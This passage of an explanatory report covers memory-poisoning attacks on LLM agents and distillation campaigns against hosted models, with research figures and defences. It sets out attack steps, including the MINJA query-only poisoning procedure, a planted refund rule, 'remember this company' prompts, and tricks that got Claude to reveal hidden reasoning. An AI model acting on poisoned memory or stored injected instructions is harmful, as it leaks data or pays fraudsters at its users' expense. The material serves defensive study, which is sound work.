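The adversary must first get an entry into the assistant's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this happens. The assistant may save something because someone tells it to, or because its standing instructions are to save whatever seems useful. It may also summarise a long conversation to free up space, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases the model decides what to keep, so it can store text from a web page or email that the user never asked it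 to save.

Who suffers depends on who shares the store:

- *Private memory* affects one person. An adversary has to reach it through something that person opens, such as a document or a link. The researchers behind *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used outside content to plant false memories about users in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.
- *Shared memory* lets one user's entry influence the answers that others get.
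- *Document stores* hold material such as help articles or a company wiki, which staff or customers can edit. Assistants search them in much the same way, and Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, count them as a form of memory. According to *SMSR* (2026), an earlier attack called AgentPoison succeeded 62.6% of the time against such stores. It required permission to write to the store, which anyone who edits the company wiki already has.

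Some products combine private and shared memory. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has private entries for each user's preferences and shared entries for facts about a software project (GitHub, 2026).

### Lasting entries and one-off injections

*Prompt injection* is text that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction, such as a command hidden in an email that the user asked it to summarise. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email which falsely states that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference might also leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its prompt.

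Dash and colleagues tested how often two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, store such entries and are later affected by them. Both agents ran the same model. On average, OpenClaw stored the adversary's content in 34% of cases, and 17% of the stored entries affected a later session. Hermes stored it in 67% of cases, and 65% of those entries had an effect. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, which makes it better at remembering but also easier to poison. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

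A lasting entry need not contain an instruction. One of the test documents stated that re-entering a password at a certain web address was standard procedure for staying on the office WiFi. Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection detectors. The best caught 84% of attacks with telltale signs such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience.

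### An attack that uses only ordinary questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, introduced the best-known attack on shared memory, MINJA. The adversary is an ordinary user who cannot open the memory or alter anyone else's questions. Suppose this person wants a hospital's assistant to return patient B's prescriptions whenever a doctor asks about patient A:

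1. The adversary asks a normal question about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data are now stored under B.
2. The assistant accepts this, looks up B, and stores the question together with its reasoning.
3. The adversary asks again with shorter and shorter notes. The assistant retrieves its own earlier records as examples, so it keeps making the substitution even after the note has gone.
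4. A doctor later asks a similar question about A. The assistant retrieves one of these normal-looking records and copies its reasoning.

The researchers tested three agents: EHRAgent, which searches medical databases, RAP, which shops online, and a question-answering agent they built themselves.

| Agent and task | Attack records stored | Later requests that went wrong as intended |
|---|---|---|
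| EHRAgent, patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, medicines | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP with GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP with GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, with either model | 100% | 68.9% |

The overall averages were 98.2% for storing and 76.8% for triggering.

These results assume that all users share one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that this is common, citing a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone". But that setting lets OpenAI train on users' content; it does not put one user's memories into another user's prompt. For systems with separate memories, they argue that an adversary could hijack the victim's account, which is a much harder attack.

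The memory also started nearly empty, with four records for EHRAgent and none for the other agents. The researchers then mixed the attack with 30 to 50 honest requests that had nothing to do with the victim.

### Does the attack survive a full memory?

Dong and colleagues found that adding honest requests sometimes weakened the attack. Raising their number from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on patient records from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate stayed above 80% on medicines and shopping.

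*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a far steeper drop. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. With six genuine records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to about 6% and 0%. The paper calls this setting realistic, but six records is very few, and the test covered only one question about one patient. When the system retrieved ten records instead of three, and the adversary sent four attack requests instead of two, success rose to 38% and 27%.

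*MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeated MINJA with much larger memories, which held 5,842 records for the medical tasks and 2,000 for the others. It also measured the attack's success when a language model screened the adversary's requests for signs of manipulation.

| Task | Original experiment | Large memory | Large memory and screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 57% | 60% | 8% |
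| Medicines | 90% | 66% | 0% |
| Shopping | 77–99% | 9% | 0% |
| Coding | Not tested | 30% | 15% |

The attack therefore still works on some tasks when the memory is large, at least without screening. The comparison with the original is rough, because Chen and colleagues used a different model and allowed about a third as many attack requests for medicines and shopping. The screen is also less protective than the last column suggests, because it caught at most 7.4% of the records from a newer attack that Chen and colleagues designed to evade it. That attack still succeeded 57% to 91% of the time.

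The two replications got different results on patient records partly because they retrieved entries differently. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. By this measure, a request that names only patient A is closer to genuine records about A than to a record with an added note about B. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the system retrieved a MINJA record for 4% of requests with edit distance and 75% with embeddings.

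Chen and colleagues also left genuine records about the targeted patients out of the memory, so its only records about them were false. A hospital assistant's memory would probably hold many questions about a patient who has been on a ward for weeks. Neither team tested a large memory with many genuine records about the victim.

Yang and colleagues studied a different route, in which the agent reads poisoned material once, during a task. They loaded five memory systems with about 50 benign conversations each before the attack. This weakened the poison in every system, and it then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. But across a series of tasks, it caused harm at least once in 45% of runs on the worst system and in 13% to 31% of runs on three others. The fifth system, Letta, was unharmed. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poison from tools or other agents did more damage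 than poison in a user's own messages.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses already try to write to the private memories that assistants keep for their users. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This looks to the assistant like a request from its user.

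Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked through AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. The companies were all real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained whole paragraphs of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, whose makers market them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", meaning a cheap way to get chatbots to recommend a business.

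These figures show that companies have tried to influence assistants' memories, but not that they have succeeded. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry or how many later recommendations changed. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

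Microsoft advises people to check where such links lead and to delete stored memories they do not recognise. This helps only if people look, and an entry like "trusted source for event planning" is easy to overlook in a long list.

### A false refund rule

Liu and colleagues mention an attacker who plants a rule that a customer-service agent should approve urgent refunds without checking them. Suppose a shop's support assistant keeps one memory for all customers and can pay refunds itself. A customer tells it that, under a new policy, urgent refunds need no proof of purchase. The assistant summarises the conversation and stores the claim. Whenever someone later asks for an urgent refund, the system retrieves the claim and the assistant pays. If 20 people a week exploit this to falsely claim $150 each, the shop loses $3,000 a week.

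The shop could prevent the wider harm by storing each customer's memories separately. The adversary might still get their own refunds, but nobody else's request would retrieve the rule. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which dividing the store by user, or checking who owned an entry before using it, stopped entries from crossing between users. However, the assistant could no longer use one customer's report of a faulty charger to help the next. A GitHub trial suggests how much memory can help. According to Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview*, developers merged 90% of the code changes that Copilot's agent proposed with memory and 83% of those it proposed without. Separating memories might lose only part of that benefit, because the trial compared memory with no memory at all.

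If the shop keeps a shared memory, it can record who wrote each entry. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a system that links every change to the session that made it. The shop could then ignore anything customers say about refund policy, but it would also ignore a customer who correctly points out that the website gives an outdated returns period. Authorship is hard to preserve when the assistant merges several conversations into one summary, so the shop may have to store more entries, with more repetition.

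The next chance to stop the rule is before it becomes available to other customers. A member of staff could approve each shared entry, and would probably reject this one. At 500 proposed entries a day and 30 seconds each, review would take more than four hours a day, and useful entries would have to wait. It takes less staff time to let agents read a company-wide store but write only to stores for individual users, an arrangement that Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives as an example. Nothing from customers then enters the shared store unless staff add it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes letting software promote entries to trusted memory, but only in a fixed format and with little authority, which rules out most free-form notes.

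Language models are unreliable at approving entries for an assistant's memory. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had models score how trustworthy each proposed entry was. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so nothing was saved. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with perfect scores, and 54 of them were poisoned.

Once the system retrieves the rule, the assistant can still treat it as information rather than an instruction. The prompt could present it as something a customer once claimed, and the payment software could require a matching order regardless of what the assistant believes. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports that many agents tend to trust retrieved memories without checking them again. Copilot's shared entries cite the code that supports them, and the agent checks the citation before relying on the entry. When GitHub planted false entries with irrelevant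 or invented citations, its agents consistently noticed and corrected them.

This works well for code, because the agent can read the code and check whether the entry is true. A shop's order database can show whether someone bought a kettle, but not whether a manager promised them an exception, so some honest customers would lose refunds they were due. An assistant that never obeyed stored text would also fail to reply in French to a user who had earlier asked it to. Where there is no such record, an operator can compare the retrieved entries with each other, but this produces many false alarms. When Chen and colleagues tested one such tool, A-MemGuard, on patient records, it flagged 68% of the retrieved MINJA entries and 43% of the legitimate ones.

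Expiry limits how long a missed entry can do harm. GitHub deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, but the timer may restart when Copilot checks an entry and uses it. Without a good check, an often-used false rule would never expire, because each fraudulent refund would count as a use. The shop could instead delete every entry 28 days after storing it. At $3,000 a week, that would cap the loss at $12,000, unless the adversary planted the rule again. But the assistant would also have to relearn all its true entries each month, including those that rarely come up.

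After discovering the fraud, the shop can roll the memory back. Anthropic keeps a permanent version of each change for this purpose. Restoring the whole memory to its state before the attack removes the false rule, but also everything useful the assistant has learned since. Deleting only the original entry preserves the rest, but may leave copies of the rule behind, because an assistant that acts on a false rule may record that it did so. In Yang and colleagues' basic attack, such later entries were present in 18% to 40% of the tasks for which the system retrieved poisoned entries, depending on the memory system. To remove every copy, the shop needs a record of which entries influenced which others. It also has to recover the refunds separately.

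## Customers who query a model to copy it

A customer can exploit a hosted model by sending it prompts, saving the answers and training a competing model on them, without changing the original or harming its other users. The aim is to copy the model's general abilities, whereas attackers who recover other contributors' records are looking for facts about particular people.

### Training one model on another's answers

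*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In its original form, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. A teacher that labels a photograph 80% "dog" and 19% "wolf" gives the student more information than the single word "dog". Many providers now restrict access to these probabilities, so someone copying a commercial language model usually works from its text. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe the procedure:

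1. Collect prompts that cover the abilities the student should learn.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers.
3. Fine-tune the student on the prompts and answers.

Answers are most valuable when they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn how to break a problem into steps. The teacher can also grade the student's own answers, and those grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

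AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many customers fine-tune small models on a larger model's answers. Operators object when customers use those answers to build a rival model, which the terms of service often forbid. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that copy a model's abilities without permission. An operator can rarely tell from a single prompt whether it belongs to such a campaign.

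### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access.

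| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence linking the campaign to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
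| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, received confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions. Outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic described the kinds of evidence but did not publish the records.

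The campaign's size is hard to see from any one account. On average, each account sent:

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges

Anthropic did not state how long the campaigns lasted, but over 30 days the average account would have made about 22 exchanges a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected the average account. Cutting the total by nine-tenths would have required a limit of about 67, low enough to drive away many paying customers, and the companies doing the copying could have opened more accounts. One proxy network already ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

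The average also varied by company. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have sent more than 3,400 exchanges on average. A limit would have restricted Moonshot more than the others.

### Relayed requests and bought transcripts

In September 2026, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
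|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures are far higher than February's, but better detection may explain part of the increase.

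Moonshot and DeepSeek had also begun forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passing off Claude's answers as their own models' and saving exchanges for training. Because these prompts came from people doing real work, they would lack the repetitive structure of prompts written for distillation. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The practice also exposed the customers' data, including passwords and company documents, to a company they did not know they were using.

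Other companies obtained answers without querying Claude themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other services. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company and sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax wanted the conversations of the proxy's users. A company that buys transcripts needs no account, so the operator cannot stop it at sign-up. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route harder to block than direct querying.

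The US government has supported the accusations. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and consider distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the details are questionable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the first releases of R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

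### Finding the campaigns in ordinary traffic

Anthropic's February report lists several defences but gives no measurements of how well they work. The first is a set of classifiers that look for signs of extraction, such as requests to write out hidden reasoning or thousands of variations on one prompt. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. It is harmless alone but suspicious when tens of thousands of versions arrive from hundreds of accounts.

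Some honest customers also send repetitive prompts. An insurer might put 50,000 claims through one template, and a university team might send thousands of test questions to compare models. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic's newer classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1% of requests. At that rate, 10 million honest requests could produce up to 10,000 false alarms. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged customers for requests that these safeguards block. The false-alarm rate does not measure how many extraction attempts get through.

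The second defence looks for accounts that act together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. But staff at one company may also share a corporate card, and students may start an assignment at the same hour. Anthropic tries to trace linked accounts to one organisation and act against them together, so a mistake could cut off a whole office. Its September report gives no error rate for this method.

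Banning only some of the accounts achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even accounts that clearly belong to one network may serve several customers.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A start-up on the day it launches a product could fit the first description, and a programmer who runs coding agents all day could fit the second.

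Identity checks are meant to make each fake account more expensive. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. It can now demand identification when an account appears to resell access or operate from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that do not comply. Honest students and founders must spend time on the checks and give up some privacy, and people without suitable documents lose access. Anthropic has not reported how many fake accounts the checks have stopped. The checks do little against stolen access keys, since the real owner may have passed them.

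Companies can share suspicious addresses and other indicators, because each company may see only part of a campaign. Zhipu, for example, collected answers from another US company's model and used Claude to grade them. Neither company would have seen the whole operation in its own traffic. But if one company wrongly flags an honest customer, that customer could lose access to several services. Neither of Anthropic's reports measures how many campaigns this sharing has exposed.

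### Hiding the reasoning

An operator that cannot identify every copier can make its answers less useful for training. Anthropic, for example, shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. In a test that 许 reports, a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. One trained on summaries scored 71.8%, which is lower but still good. Summaries also omit detail that could help developers find out why Claude made a mistake.

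Copiers have repeatedly found ways around the summaries. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. Another company asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. With each answer, Claude's interface also returned a coded reference to the hidden reasoning, which the customer sent back with the next message to continue the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new conversations.

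*Preserved thinking* describes Anthropic's response. When a customer sends back encrypted reasoning, the system checks whether the earlier messages, instructions and tools have changed, and returns an error if they have. Ordinary developers can run into the same error, because many programs shorten old messages to save space or add tools halfway through a task. Developers can let the system discard the old reasoning instead, but the model may then use many more tokens. Anthropic first applied the rule only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account.

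### Altering the answers

Operators can also alter the model's answers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences of this kind on a student model trained on answers to 10,000 prompts. Without any defence, the student solved 67.8% of a set of mathematics problems. Paraphrasing the copied model's answers as freely as possible did not lower that score, which was then 69.4%. Replacing 30% of the answers with deliberately wrong ones left the student's mathematics and coding largely unaffected, but its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

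Removing the working was the only defence that made a large difference, reducing the student's mathematics score to 31.4%. It did not reduce the coding score, probably because a program already contains most of the steps needed to solve the problem. This defence also makes the model less useful to honest customers, since someone who wants to learn algebra gets an answer with no explanation. The student's low mathematics score may also partly reflect a habit of answering without working, which further training could correct.

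A subtler method, antidistillation sampling, biases the teacher towards words that would make poor training data for a stand-in student. It reduced a student's accuracy by about 40% but also lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 20%. Libon and colleagues found that the altered answers often contained repeated passages. Deleting these before training made the student significantly more accurate and required no further queries, while honest customers would still have received the worse answers.

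The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses only for suspected copiers. This spares most customers, but a wrongly suspected customer could receive worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the usual way of testing such defences. Researchers distil a student model and measure it immediately, but a capable company would probably continue training it with reinforcement learning. The best models in the paper's experiments had both kinds of training. A defence that weakens the student after distillation may therefore protect less than it appears to.

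### The reported fall of 90% to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most favourable figures for the defences. In October, the company reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

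The fall concerns Claude's reasoning, so copiers may still be collecting large numbers of final answers. Anthropic also cannot count extraction it fails to detect. Some of the copying may have moved to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

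People who copy a model are often paying customers, which gives operators a reason to tolerate them. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic.

### How much a student gains

The number of exchanges shows how much data a company collected, but not how much its model improved. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but little of its ability. Giving a 13-billion-parameter model six times as much imitation data brought almost no improvement on tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming. The student models in Anthropic's more recent test learned from detailed reasoning, which may transfer more ability.

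Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as uneven. Copied data can quickly bring a large improvement in a skill for which a company has no training programme of its own. But the article considers most distillation fairly benign, because it consists of using a model to process and refine existing data. Measuring what DeepSeek or Moonshot gained would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the companies have the data to do this. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy therefore goes beyond the published evidence.

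### Is it theft?

A customer who pays for an account and trains a rival model on the answers may break a contract, but it is harder to call this theft, because the operator still has its model and sold the answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether collected answers count as trade secrets. Charges of unauthorised access may fit better, because the companies behind these campaigns used fraudulent credentials to get round restrictions. Using someone else's card or access key is fraud whether or not distillation is legitimate.

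Critics quickly pointed out how AI companies gather their own data. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Anthropic's attempts to make its answers less useful for training also resemble artists' use of Nightshade, a program meant to protect their pictures from AI developers.

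Just Security replies that authors can sue American AI companies in American courts, while the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fake accounts and may pass what they learn to China's military. These differences are a reason to treat the two cases differently, but they do not show that the American companies had permission to use the books. Lichtenberg's article contains no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Martindale reports that China's government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

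Just Security argues that technical defences alone will not deter the companies. It recommends that the US government put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which would restrict exports to them, and impose financial sanctions if they continue. Zhipu's record suggests that listing them may not be enough. The United States put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, and Anthropic was still finding Zhipu's accounts in July 2026.
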